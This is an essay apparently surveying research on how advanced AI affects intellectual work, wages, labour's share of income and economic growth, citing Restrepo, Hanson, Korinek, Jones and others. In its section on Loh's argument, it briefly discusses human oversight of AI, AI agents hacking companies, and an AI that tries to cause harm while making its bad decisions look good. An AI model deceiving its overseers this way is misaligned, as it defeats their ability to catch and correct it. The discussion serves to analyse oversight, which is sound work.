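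Most of the jobs that Imas expects to last, such as personal chef, tailor and craft brewer, are not what most people mean by intellectual work, and neither is playing the banjo. The exceptions include teachers and therapists, and writers and debaters may belong with them. Susskind distinguishes between the outcome of a task and the process behind it. A preference for the process is the only kind of preference that a better machine can't satisfy.

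A student who wants to pass an algebra exam will probably switch to a machine that explains algebra better than a teacher does. Her parents may still want an adult who expects her in class and notices when she is unhappy. A school could satisfy both by letting the machine teach and employing a person to look after the class. That person's work would still be valuable, but it would no longer require knowing algebra.

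**Therapy.** Susskind thinks machines already understand what people feel very well, but can't feel it with them unless they become conscious. A client who wants to stop having panic attacks needs only understanding and a good plan, but one who wants another person to know what she has been through needs a human, however capable machines become. The human who listens to her doesn't also have to make the plan.

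A reader of thrillers may not care who wrote them, whereas a memoir loses its point if nobody lived the events in it. When readers want the author's own thoughts, their preference for human writers protects intellectual work. But they can't tell whose thoughts they are getting, because an author can publish a machine's book under her own name. Honest writers would therefore need some way to prove they wrote their books, as chess tournaments need staff to catch players using engines.

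Live debate is one of the kinds of intellectual work safest from AI, because the audience can watch two people think and argue without help. Human chess has survived for the same reason, even though programs such as Stockfish play better than any person. But live debate is likely to employ very few people.

In an experiment that Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, participants bid for art prints and learned how much AI had contributed to each. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made prints but only 21% to that of AI-made prints, apparently because people assume that anything an AI made could be made again. This result is more encouraging for painters than for novelists, who make their living by selling many copies of the same text.

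Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults on whether the core tasks of 940 occupations should be taken over, first by today's AI and then by AI that outperforms people at a much lower cost. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that the share of occupations with majority support for automation rose from 30% to 58%. So in many occupations, people object because of AI's current limits, and their objections should fade as it improves.

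*Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) found that people considered about 12% of occupations off-limits to AI, however good it was. Respondents rated statements about each job, such as that they would feel betrayed if they learned AI was doing it, and an occupation counted as off-limits if its average score was clearly above the neutral point. This group includes clergy, childcare workers and therapists, and *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, adds artists, athletes and funeral directors. Each participant in the first study rated only ten occupations, so each occupation's score comes from about 25 people, and any one job's place in the group is less certain than the group as a whole.

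These answers also describe what people think should happen, which may differ from what they will buy or use. Someone who tells a researcher that therapists must be human may still use a free AI app late at night. And between 94% and 96% of respondents approved of AI as a tool that supports human workers. If that includes letting a therapist ask AI what to say next, respondents could have a human therapist while AI does the intellectual work.

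People who do the work sometimes object to using AI more than their customers do. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they would give to AI. One lecturer would let it find the key points for a lecture but not write the whole thing, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". Objections like this mean that people still do some of the thinking themselves for now, but lecturers who object will have to compete with colleagues who don't.

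Like the Fields medallists, the computer scientist Oded Goldreich cares more about what humans can understand than about what machines can prove (*On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians*). Work aimed at human understanding is intellectual by definition. But it mainly benefits the person who gains the understanding, so she can earn a living from it only if somebody else wants her to understand. Etingof and Gerovitch hope that universities will want this, and they describe future mathematicians as stewards of a shared culture.

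### Judges and legislators

Human-reserved work is work that law or shared morality keeps for people, even when those it affects would rather have a machine. For example, a defendant who trusts software more than judges still can't choose to be judged by software. Human-preferred work, by contrast, depends on individual choice, as when a patient chooses a human therapist.

Some people want human judges because they expect them to be fairer or to explain their reasons better. Fairer machines with clearer explanations would remove that reason. Others believe that people have a right to be judged by another person, who shares their nature and can be held responsible. Susskind notes that only the second belief can withstand any improvement in machines, and he expects that improvement to test it severely.

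Suppose human judges convict one innocent defendant in 100 and a machine convicts one in 10,000. In a country that tries 50,000 innocent people a year, keeping human judges would mean 500 wrongful convictions a year instead of five. Someone who believes in a right to a human judge regardless of outcomes has to accept 495 additional wrongful convictions a year or decide that outcomes matter too.

Nobody knows at what point most people would accept AI in roles where they now resist it. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, designed an experiment to find out, with about 1,500 American adults. Participants are asked how much better, fairer or cheaper an AI judge or an autonomous weapon would have to be before they accepted it, and the experiment tests whether human oversight changes their answer. Participants also make a decision about a donation, which should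 be more informative than their opinions alone.

Whether a human judge still does intellectual work depends on why the law requires a human. If the only reason is to have somebody to hold responsible, she can sign what the machine wrote. If defendants have a right to a person's judgment, she has to weigh the evidence herself. That will be hard once everyone knows the machine is usually right, because she will have to defend every disagreement with it and nobody will question her when she agrees. A court could require judges to write down their own verdict before they see the machine's, but it would then have to decide what to do when the two differ.

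Legislators have a better claim to keep doing real work. A machine may predict the effects of a tax cut better than any of them, but the prediction doesn't settle whether the country should want those effects. Still, a legislator who can't follow the prediction has to choose between machine-written summaries, and whoever writes them can influence the choice. There are also very few such jobs, with only 535 voting members in the United States Congress.

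Whether work stays reserved for people depends on law, so the long-term outcome can't be predicted reliably. One country may require human judges for centuries while its neighbour replaces them in a decade.

### Loh's argument that control will create jobs

There could be many more reserved jobs if they included all jobs overseeing AI. The mathematician Po-Shen Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, expects overseeing AI to create more skilled jobs than there are people to fill them.

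He starts from the axiom that humans should help humanity flourish. He argues that no species has ever given control over its own future to a much less capable one, so people can't count on far more capable AI to let them decide and must keep control themselves. Older software followed instructions that programmers wrote, but nobody can read a modern AI model's artificial neurons in the same way, and AI agents have already hacked into companies. He concludes that every point at which AI could do serious damage, from banking to drinking water, needs a human expert in charge, which he says would create a "tsunami of skilled jobs". There would be far more such points than experts, and those without an expert would fail. AI companies would therefore have to slow down to the pace of the people overseeing them, or disasters would force them to.

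Loh infers what employers will pay for from what people should do. But a water company will hire an engineer if the law requires it, or if it expects to lose more from failures than she costs, not because humanity needs her. Loh accepts part of this objection, since he says that humans are optional without the axiom. His forecast of jobs therefore assumes that many industries will adopt the axiom and act on it, or that disasters will be bad enough to persuade them.

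Loh argues that people must not hand over control to AI, because a much less capable species has never controlled a more capable one. By the same reasoning, posting an expert at every control point may not work either. The jobs he describes make most sense while AI is capable enough to be dangerous but experts can still keep up with it.

Other researchers doubt that experts can keep up even now. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having a human overseer doesn't make oversight reliable. Companies tell users to review what AI agents do, but give them almost none of the tools they need to do it. Long-term use of automated systems also weakens the critical thinking that oversight requires. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, which Loh mentions was hacked by AI agents, so they have more reason than most to want oversight that works. All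 three researchers think better design could help, and they ask developers to build systems that support overseers' judgment and keep their skills from fading.

Better AI makes the overseer's job harder in another way. Suppose an engineer at the water company reviews 200 of an AI's decisions a day and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. If one decision in 1,000 is bad, she sees a bad one about every five working days and blocks about ten good ones in that time. If the AI improves until only one decision in 100,000 is bad, she sees a bad one about every 500 working days and blocks about 1,000 good ones in that time. She may also have grown bored by then. Unless the rare bad decision is catastrophic, the company would be better off without her. Loh worries most about an AI that is trying to cause harm, which would also try to make its bad decisions look like good ones.

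But people can sometimes check work that they couldn't do or fully understand. The engineer can test the water for bacteria without following the AI's reasons for changing the chlorine dose, and mathematicians rely on Lean to check proofs that no person has read in full. This is the best defence of Loh's proposal, and it works wherever people can easily measure a result before it does any damage. But those checks are also the easiest to automate. Imas expects monitoring AI to be a transitional job for people, and thinks the lasting jobs will be in the relational sector.

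Loh could reply that when the stakes are high, society shouldn't rely on one machine to check another, even if the second machine is better at checking than any person. This moral demand, like the one for human judges, could keep many people employed whether or not they improve the water. Only some of them would be doing intellectual work, though. An engineer who can tell when the AI is wrong has a harder job than before. If she can't tell, the company is paying only for her signature, which someone without engineering training could provide.

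## Wages and labour's share of income once machines can do all work

If a company keeps a worker only for her signature, her wage depends on a law or on somebody's preference. Most other people's pay depends on how much their work adds to output, so economists have modelled how that amount changes as machines take over more tasks. In most of their models, labour's share of income becomes very small once machines can do everything. The results for wages differ, largely because economists make different assumptions about what else would be scarce.

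### Hanson's model of rising and then falling wages

Machines have replaced workers for two centuries, while wages have risen. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson built a model that fits this history but in which wages can eventually fall.

In his model the economy has many kinds of job, and doing one of them better makes the others more valuable. A computer that takes over a firm's accounts replaces the bookkeeper, but it also lets the firm grow and hire more salespeople. People have a bigger advantage over computers in some jobs than in others. As computers get cheaper, they first take the jobs where that advantage is smallest, then those where it is larger.

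While computers do few jobs, most workers' wages rise with output per person. Once computers do most jobs, an employer who finds people too expensive can buy another machine, so wages fall about as fast as the price of computers. Hanson assumed that this price halves every two years. At that rate, a wage of $40 an hour would fall to $1.25 in ten years. He noted that wages might fall below what a person needs to survive.

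Hanson calculated that computers could go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years if output per person grew by 22% a year. This assumes that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job that is fairly hard to automate as in one that is fairly easy.

He also described a way for wages to keep rising. If people go on spending a fixed part of their income on services that only humans can provide, total pay for those services grows with the economy. And people who own a share of the machines could get richer even while wages fall.

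### Restrepo's two premises

Restrepo's model, the source of the tax adviser's $3 fee, gives a better outcome for wages. He first assumes AGI as he defines it, meaning that some finite amount of compute, perhaps an enormous one, can replace a person in any kind of work. For physical work, "compute" includes both computing power and the energy to run machines. He includes even therapy, because he thinks enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best medical AI in the world because it lacked that touch.

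His other premise is that the supply of compute grows without bound. This is not literally true, and he cites an estimate that the long-run ceiling is about 10⁵⁴ operations per second. But his results require only a very large supply, far below that ceiling.

He then divides all work into two kinds, both of which include intellectual work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more valuable, for output to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods, making decisions and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity while the economy grows, without its price rising excessively. His examples include literature, design, hospitality, judicial work and perhaps the work of academic economists.

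Restrepo proves that machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Suppose only people could run power stations, and that this was bottleneck work. The number of people would limit how much of it got done while everything else grew, so an extra hour of it would become more and more valuable. Eventually that hour would be worth more than the compute needed to replace it, however much that was, and someone would automate the work. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because when a very large country trades with a very small one, the large country may make both goods, and its costs then set their relative price.

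People can keep doing supplementary work because its price never has to rise high enough to justify using compute for it. A novelist might keep her job even though AI could do it, because the compute is worth more running a power station.

### From multiplying to adding

An invented economy illustrates what happens to output and wages. It has 100 workers and two kinds of work, planning and building. A person can do one unit of either in an hour. Output in dollars an hour is 20 × √(planning × building), so both kinds of work are bottlenecks, and output is zero without either one. Replacing a planner with a machine takes 1 unit of compute. Replacing a builder takes 100 units, once somebody works out how to automate building.

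| What machines can do | Units of compute | Output an hour | Hourly wage | Labour's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | $1,000 | $10 | 100% |
| Planning | 10,000 | $20,000 | $100 | 50% |
| Planning | 1,000,000 | $200,000 | $1,000 | 50% |
| Planning and building | 1,000,000 | $1,010,000 | $100 | 1% |

In the first half of Hanson's account, machines can only plan, so everyone works as a builder. Output depends on compute multiplied by labour, so more compute makes each builder more valuable, and without builders output would be zero.

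When machines can also build, a builder only adds a little to what the machines are building already. As with the tax adviser, her work is worth the compute it saves, which here is 100 units an hour. Compute and labour now form a single pool:

output = A × (compute + 100 × number of workers)

Here A, the output from one unit of compute, is $1. If all 100 workers left, output would fall by only about 1%, from $1,010,000 to $1,000,000. Restrepo shows that this switch from multiplying to adding happens for any way of combining different kinds of work, as long as doubling all of them doubles output.

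An hour of building saves 100 units of compute at $1 each, so the builder earns $100 an hour. If she planned instead, she would save only 1 unit and earn $1. People therefore earn the most from the work that takes machines the most compute, which may not be the work people find hardest. In this economy, people can still earn money from manual work but almost none from intellectual work.

Wages in supplementary work have a ceiling too. If novelists earned more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, publishers would use the compute instead. So novelists' pay can't grow as fast as the economy, even though their jobs may be stable.

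### How many doublings until labour's share is 1%?

However much compute the economy adds, the 100 workers go on earning $10,000 an hour between them. If compute grows tenfold, labour's share falls from 1% to 0.1%. In general, labour's share can be no larger than

people's compute ÷ (people's compute + machines' compute)

where "people's compute" is the amount that machines would need to replicate everyone's work.

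Suppose that replacing one person takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, Restrepo's lower estimate for a human brain. Eight billion people then amount to 8 × 10²⁵, which is 80,000 times his figure of 10²¹ for the world's computers. Computers would match people after about 16 doublings, when labour's share would still be half. After about 7 more doublings, computers would have 99 times as much compute as people, and labour's share would be 1%. With his higher estimate of 10¹⁸ per brain, labour's share would reach half after about 23 doublings and 1% after about 30.

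His figure for the stock of computing power, from early 2023, is badly out of date. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI's estimate that the largest sites hold the equivalent of about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 27% of the world's AI compute. That implies about 44 million H100s worldwide. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the stock in July 2026 was about 4.4 × 10²² operations per second. This estimate may be too high, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at just over 15 million H100s in January, but halving the stock would add only one doubling to each answer.

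Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* measures the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually double every nine months too. The table uses both rates.

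| Operations per second to replace one person | Labour's share is half after | Labour's share is 1% after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 1 doubling (under a year) | 7 doublings (4–6 years) |
| 10¹⁶ | 11 doublings (6–8 years) | 17 doublings (10–13 years) |
| 10¹⁸ | 17 doublings (10–13 years) | 24 doublings (14–18 years) |

The first row is included because the compute in a brain may be a poor guide to the compute a job requires. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) estimates that language models use between 10¹¹ and 10¹³ operations per second on reasoning tasks. If all work took that little compute to replicate, machines would already have about half the compute of everyone in the world combined. Because people sleep and many don't have jobs, counting only the hours people actually work would lower each figure by about three doublings, where the figure is at least that large.

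These periods are counted from the point when machines can do all the essential work, and nobody knows when that will be, so none of them is a forecast. Because compute is the only capital in the model, the formula also gives a starting labour share of nearly 100%, while the real figure in rich countries is closer to 60%. The results are best treated as upper limits on labour's share at each level of compute.

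The growth rates may not last either. Eleven doublings would bring the world's stock to the equivalent of about 80 billion H100s. At today's 700 watts each, they would use around sixteen times the world's electricity output, so chips would have to become much more efficient. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, doubt that they will. They point out that ordinary processors' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer, but face the same physical limits. Without better chips or algorithms, each doubling of compute would cost twice as much as the one before.

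So far there are only hints of a slowdown. Epoch AI reports that growth in new capacity fell from roughly sixfold in 2023, but that any further slowing since 2024 is not statistically significant. Counting operations may understate the growth in useful work. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

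The stock of compute, its growth rate and the amount needed to match a human brain are all uncertain, but they affect only how long labour's share of income takes to fall. If every kind of essential work can be done with a finite amount of compute, and compute keeps growing, the share eventually falls close to zero.

### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo has a short proof that total wages in his model nevertheless end up at least as high as they were before AGI.

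Suppose AGI had pushed the average wage in the invented economy down to $6 an hour. If ten of its 100 workers moved to a zone without AGI, they would plan and build by hand, as people did before there were any machines. They would produce $10 each, or $100 an hour in total, because a tenth of the old workforce can make a tenth of the old output. The rest of the economy would lose the $60 an hour they had been adding, so total output would rise by $40 an hour. But in a competitive economy, moving workers can't raise total output, because someone would already have profited from moving them. The average wage therefore can't be below $10 an hour.

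The ten workers must be a fair sample of the workforce, so the proof applies to the average wage and not to any one person's. Someone whose skill takes very little compute to replicate could end up far poorer.

Whether workers gain or lose also depends on the starting point. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute, which is the first row of the invented economy. Today's economy looks more like the rows where machines do some of the work. Thompson and colleagues object that workers might lose by going from there to full automation, and in the invented economy they do. The wage falls 90%, from $1,000 just before machines learn to build to $100 afterwards. Restrepo's theorem still holds, because $100 is ten times what people earned before there were machines.

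The proof would still fail for a no-AGI zone that started from today's economy, because its workers would need today's computers and would have to rent them at the price users in the AGI economy would pay. So it is safer to say that wages in this model end up higher than in a world without computers, but that nobody has shown they end up higher than now.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation can bring workers large gains, though society gives up a growing part of its output. In their model, workers would do best if automation stopped just short of the last essential task.

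Thompson and colleagues also raise a political worry. Restrepo assumes that employers pay people what their work adds to output, but the owners of AI companies might be able to set other rules if they became rich enough to dominate politics.

### A smooth transition or an abrupt one

Restrepo describes two extreme paths to the AGI economy. In one, the methods exist but compute is scarce. Suppose machines in the invented economy could build from the start. Nobody would spend 100 units of compute on replacing a builder while compute was scarce and builders were cheap. As compute grew, the wage would rise from $10 to $100. At 10,000 units, letting machines build would just become worthwhile, and the wage would stay at $100 from then on. Nobody would ever earn $1,000 or see their pay suddenly collapse.

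In the other case, compute is plentiful but no one knows how to automate building. As compute accumulates, builders become so valuable that they earn $1,000 an hour. Then a laboratory finds a way to automate building, and their wage drops to $100 overnight.

Real workers do several tasks, which makes the effect on wages more complicated. When compute is scarce, a worker's pay dips for a while each time machines take over one of her tasks, and she gradually moves to the others. Total wages rise throughout. When methods are scarce, each breakthrough automates a whole task at once. People who can still do tasks that machines can't earn a large premium until the last of those tasks is automated.

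Both routes lead to the last row of the table, so in this model the speed and order of automation don't affect where labour's share or wages end up. They do matter a great deal to people who have debts to pay from their wages in the meantime.

There is good evidence that compute is scarce now. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, seems to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. This scarcity limits the work AI can already do, while missing methods are still the obstacle to the rest. Thompson and colleagues expect the automation of some tasks to be limited by compute and that of others by the need for better AI. A translator's wages might therefore fall gradually, while a surgeon's show no decline for years and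 then drop suddenly.

Korinek and Suh show that wages can also collapse before machines can do everything. In one of their simulations, AI quickly automates a large share of work, perhaps most office jobs, but many harder tasks remain. At first there is too little capital to keep the displaced workers productive, so wages collapse. Investment then catches up, and wages start to grow again around the ninth year. A collapse in wages would therefore not prove that machines can do all work.

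### Land, minerals and energy

The no-AGI zone needs land for its workers. Suppose its ten workers produce $100 an hour on land that rents for $20 an hour. If firms in the AGI economy bid the rent up to $150 to build data centres there, the zone can't pay, and the proof no longer establishes a floor under wages. Restrepo acknowledges this. His result on wages assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce.

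Korinek and Suh add a factor in fixed supply, such as land, minerals or energy, and assume it receives 10% of income. In one scenario, machines automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so some work is always left for people. Wages in this scenario grow forever without the fixed factor, but with it they peak after about ten years, and after about 25 years a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does.

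This happens because each new machine has less land or fewer minerals to work with than the last, and so adds less output. Eventually investors stop building more. But automation continues to push people into fewer and fewer tasks, and capital is no longer growing to raise the value of those tasks.

The same mechanism explains why Hanson and Restrepo disagree about wages. Hanson assumed that doubling every input would less than double output, so as machines multiply, each one adds less, and so does a person it can replace. Restrepo assumes that doubling every input doubles output, so a unit of compute in the invented economy is always worth $1. Wages have a floor if compute keeps its value, but not if land or energy runs short.

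Restrepo replies that AGI would help people find more energy and make better use of land, so these limits may matter less than they seem to. This is reasonable, at least until growth gets close to physical limits. Restrepo also argues that even if wages fell, the total of wages and rents would still rise, and people own the land just as they own their labour. This is true of people as a group, but someone who owns no land would have no rent to make up for lower wages.

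Thompson and colleagues doubt the assumption about doubling for another reason. Output, as Restrepo uses it, measures what consumers value. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment, rather than buying twice as much of everything. Some of what they want, such as the best house in town, can't be multiplied.

The prediction about labour's share is better established than the one about wages. A fixed factor changes the exact result, because labour's share stops falling once investors stop adding capital, and it settles above zero. But that level is tiny if the economy has accumulated a lot of capital by then.

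### If some physical work can't be automated

The claim about labour's share fails if there is some essential work that machines can never do. Bara adds this condition to Restrepo's model, drawing on Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking across a room or folding a shirt is often harder for machines than doing mathematics. He assumes that machines can do all cognitive work but that no amount of compute can replace people in at least one essential physical task. In his version, workers keep a fixed share of income forever.

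In the invented economy, while machines can plan but not build, labour's share stays at 50% however much compute there is, and the wage rises from $100 to $1,000. Workers would be richer than ever, but intellectual work would still be obsolete, because nobody would need a human planner and anyone who planned for a living would earn far more by learning to build. Intellectual work can therefore become obsolete without labour's share falling to zero, so a high labour share would not be evidence against the forecast that it will.

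Any physical task that people do is unlikely to require infinite compute, since the human body is a physical object that does it on about 100 watts. Bara accepts that if the compute required is only very large, continued growth in compute will eventually automate physical work too. In his numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. The dates are arbitrary, since they assume half a million workers and compute that grows by 22% a year. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales have, machines would take over physical work after about 20 years.

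A better reason to assume an infinite cost is that some customers insist on a person, as chess fans do. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, and Hanson makes the same exception. If people always spent 5% of their income on such things, labour's share would never fall below 5%, and wages would grow as fast as the economy.

But labour's share stays constant only if spending on human work keeps pace with all other spending. Bara gets this result by assuming a Cobb–Douglas production function, in which each kind of work always receives the same fraction of income. If people spend a smaller and smaller fraction of their income on human performers as they get richer, as Trammell thinks they have since the Dark Ages, labour's share can still fall towards zero.

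Thompson and colleagues add that a few jobs like these would not keep the rest of the economy dependent on people. Output would grow without limit if AGI automated enough kinds of work, even if not all. For example, the economy would still grow without human runners, even if nothing could replace them at running.

### When a falling share means higher wages

Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, long before machines can do all work. In the United States, the share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling share caused about 16% of the growth in real wages from 1954 to 2019, and argue that it did so by letting employers make better use of their capital.

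They prove that, for any given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at a particular labour share. More automation raises wages when the labour share is above that level and lowers them when it is below. They estimate that the United States and eleven other rich countries are all above it, so further automation should raise average pay in each.

This result applies to the next step in automation, not to full automation. In their model, a labour share of zero means a wage of zero unless capital grows, so an economy that kept automating without investing would eventually pass the point where wages are highest, and its workers would become poorer. The estimates are also fragile because the formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so the answer can change with the unit used to measure capital. Their analysis also assumes competition. If labour's share falls because companies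 gain the power to raise prices or hold down pay, they expect wages to fall too.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, consider an economy where machines do almost everything. In their model, total labour income depends on how many tasks still require a person, how much AI helps people with those tasks, and how much capital and artificial labour the economy has. Suppose the number of human tasks halves each year. If better tools and more capital raise the income from each remaining task by 50% a year, total labour income shrinks by a quarter every year, towards zero. If they triple it each year, total labour income grows by half every year.

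Edhan and Hellman also distinguish tasks from jobs. A job has several core tasks, and a person keeps it until machines can do all of them. If every job had ten core tasks, drawn at random from all tasks, people would still hold 65% of jobs when machines could do 90% of tasks. They would hold just under 10% of jobs when machines could do 99% of tasks, and about 1% at 99.9%. Most jobs would therefore disappear only after machines could do more than 90% of tasks. In reality, the tasks within a job tend to be similar, so some jobs would disappear much earlier.

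Near the end, jobs and tasks disappear at the same rate. In the case where total labour income shrinks by a quarter each year, the number of human jobs halves each year, so the average income per remaining job rises by 50% a year. Looking only at those jobs would give the false impression that workers as a whole were better off than ever.

It is less clear whether the people in those jobs would keep the money. If the number of people who want to work stays the same, the hourly wage in this model still falls to zero, because everyone competes for the remaining work. The last few human specialists could stay rich only if something, such as a licence or a rare skill, stopped others from doing their work for less.

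## Whether growth speeds up, and what would limit it

In most of these models, labour's share of income falls because the number of machines grows while the number of people doesn't. If machines can also build and improve other machines, the economy might grow much faster than it does now. Faster growth may therefore be another robust property. Christiano expected growth to become at least ten times faster, and gave three reasons.

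AI could speed up AI research, including the research that improves AI itself. Suppose AIs doing this research halve the cost of running AI in one year. The same budget then pays for twice as many of them, so the next halving takes six months and the one after that takes three. If this pattern continued, progress would become infinite at the end of the second year. Christiano didn't think this would literally happen, because discoveries get harder to make, but he expected AI to get very far past human level before that mattered. If each halving takes twice as much research as the last, every halving takes a year and progress never speeds up. METR has found that AI already speeds up AI research at Anthropic, but that doesn't show how quickly the remaining discoveries get harder.

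Machines can also multiply faster than people. Raising and educating a worker takes about twenty years, while a factory could build a robot in a day. Once machines do all the work, the economy could grow as fast as robots can make more robots, even if nobody invents anything new.

Christiano's other argument is that growth has sped up before. The world economy took more than 1,500 years to double around 8000 BC, about 150 years in the seventeenth century and about 15 years in the twentieth. Extending the trend up to 1950 would make growth infinite sometime this century, but Christiano acknowledged that the trend didn't continue. In the United States, growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future*, even though that period includes electrification and the computer.

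One common explanation is that a larger population used to produce more inventors, whose inventions then fed more people. This loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer society could build more machines to do research. So the long-run record supports faster growth only if machines can do research and multiply, which are Christiano's other two arguments. He used the record only to argue that much faster growth shouldn't be surprising.

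### How compute and research combine

Restrepo extends his model to science. Without AI scientists, technology can improve only as fast as the number of human researchers allows. With them, it depends on compute, so it can keep improving even if the population shrinks. In the long run,

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 2, each doubling of technology means that the next percentage gain takes four times as much research (2²).

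Suppose compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2. Research effort also grows by 20% a year, which improves technology by 10% a year, since 1.1² is about 1.2. Output then grows by 30% a year, of which 20 points come from having more compute and 10 from using it better. (The formula uses continuous growth rates, which can be added.) The long-run growth rate would be the same whether society used 5% or 50% of its compute for research, although the level of output would differ.

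The real β may be higher. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of economists' models, cites an estimate that corresponds to a β of about 3.1. With that value, output in this example would grow by 26%.

Growth of 30% a year would double the economy every two years and eight months, but the rate would stay constant, so this wouldn't be an explosion. For growth to keep accelerating, compute would have to grow faster and faster. Restrepo rules this out by assuming that compute grows at a constant rate, however rich society becomes.

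That assumption is hard to defend for an economy with plenty of energy and land. If output grows by 30% a year and compute by only 20%, society spends a shrinking share of its income on new compute, unless compute gets more expensive to build. Yet nearly all income in this economy goes to the owners of compute, so investors would have a strong reason to build more. Compute would keep growing more slowly than output only if some physical or legal limit stopped them.

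### Weak links

Restrepo's result applies once machines can do all the work that growth depends on. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) focuses more on the period before that. It treats tasks as weak links in a chain. The economy needs all of them, so those that improve most slowly hold back the rest.

Suppose a house takes four months to design and eight months to build, and a firm works on one house at a time. If AI makes the design instant, the firm can finish a house every eight months instead of every twelve, or 50% more houses a year. Improving the AI designer further wouldn't increase that number, because each house would still take eight months to build.

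More generally, if tasks that make up a share s of costs become infinitely productive, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. For the house, s is one third and σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti think 0.3 is more realistic for the whole economy. Infinitely productive software, which is about 2% of US output today, would then raise output by about 1%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, would raise it by less than a fifth. With a σ of 0.75, however, the same change would more than triple output, so a great deal depends on a number that nobody has measured for an economy like this.

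The calculation also assumes that people who lose their work add nothing elsewhere, but the firm's designers could help to build houses. And it counts only a one-off gain, although cognitive work includes inventing machines to do the remaining work.

Jones and Tonetti include invention in their simulations of future growth. If automation continues as it has since 1950, growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would have been without any acceleration. If all machines improve as quickly as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

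The slower simulation looks the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or leave that 3% to people. Decades of ordinary growth would therefore be little evidence of which will happen. The simulation based on computers is easier to check because its growth rate starts at 4.2%, more than twice the US average of about 2%.

The historical estimates behind both simulations are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, and they call this measurement "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

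Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. AI's progress in mathematics and programming supports the case for earlier automation of cognitive work. It is much weaker evidence about the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades, such as rewiring an old building or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night.

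Jones and Tonetti disagree with Restrepo less than it seems. In both models, growth speeds up a great deal once machines do everything essential. They differ on whether the last human tasks would hold the economy back. Restrepo thinks much of the work people keep will be supplementary, such as live performance, which can stay fixed while everything else grows. Jones and Tonetti's model treats every task as essential, so it fits a shortage of electricians well but not a shortage of violinists.

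### Steady growth or an explosion

Trammell and Korinek's survey shows that whether growth speeds up depends heavily on what machines can replace and what else is scarce. The table covers cases in which technology keeps improving.

| Machines can fully replace people in | What stays scarce | Long-run growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither production nor research | Human labour | No faster than before |
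| Production | Land, but machines can partly make up for it | Faster, at a steady rate |
| Production | Land, and nothing can make up for it | No lasting increase |
| Production | Nothing | The growth rate rises without limit |
| Production and research | Nothing | Output becomes infinite by some date |

In one of Hanson's models, where machines can partly substitute for land, output grows 4.3% a year while robots cost more than workers and 45% a year once robots cost less.

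Even partial automation can produce explosive growth if society reinvests what machines produce, but growth can also fade. Suppose capital, which includes machines, grows by 10% and does all research, and that β is 3.1. Technology then improves by about 3.2%. If capital earns 40% of income, roughly its current share, its growth adds another 4%, so output grows by 7.2%. If people save a constant share of output, the growth of capital also falls to 7.2%. Output then grows by only 5.2%, and growth keeps slowing.

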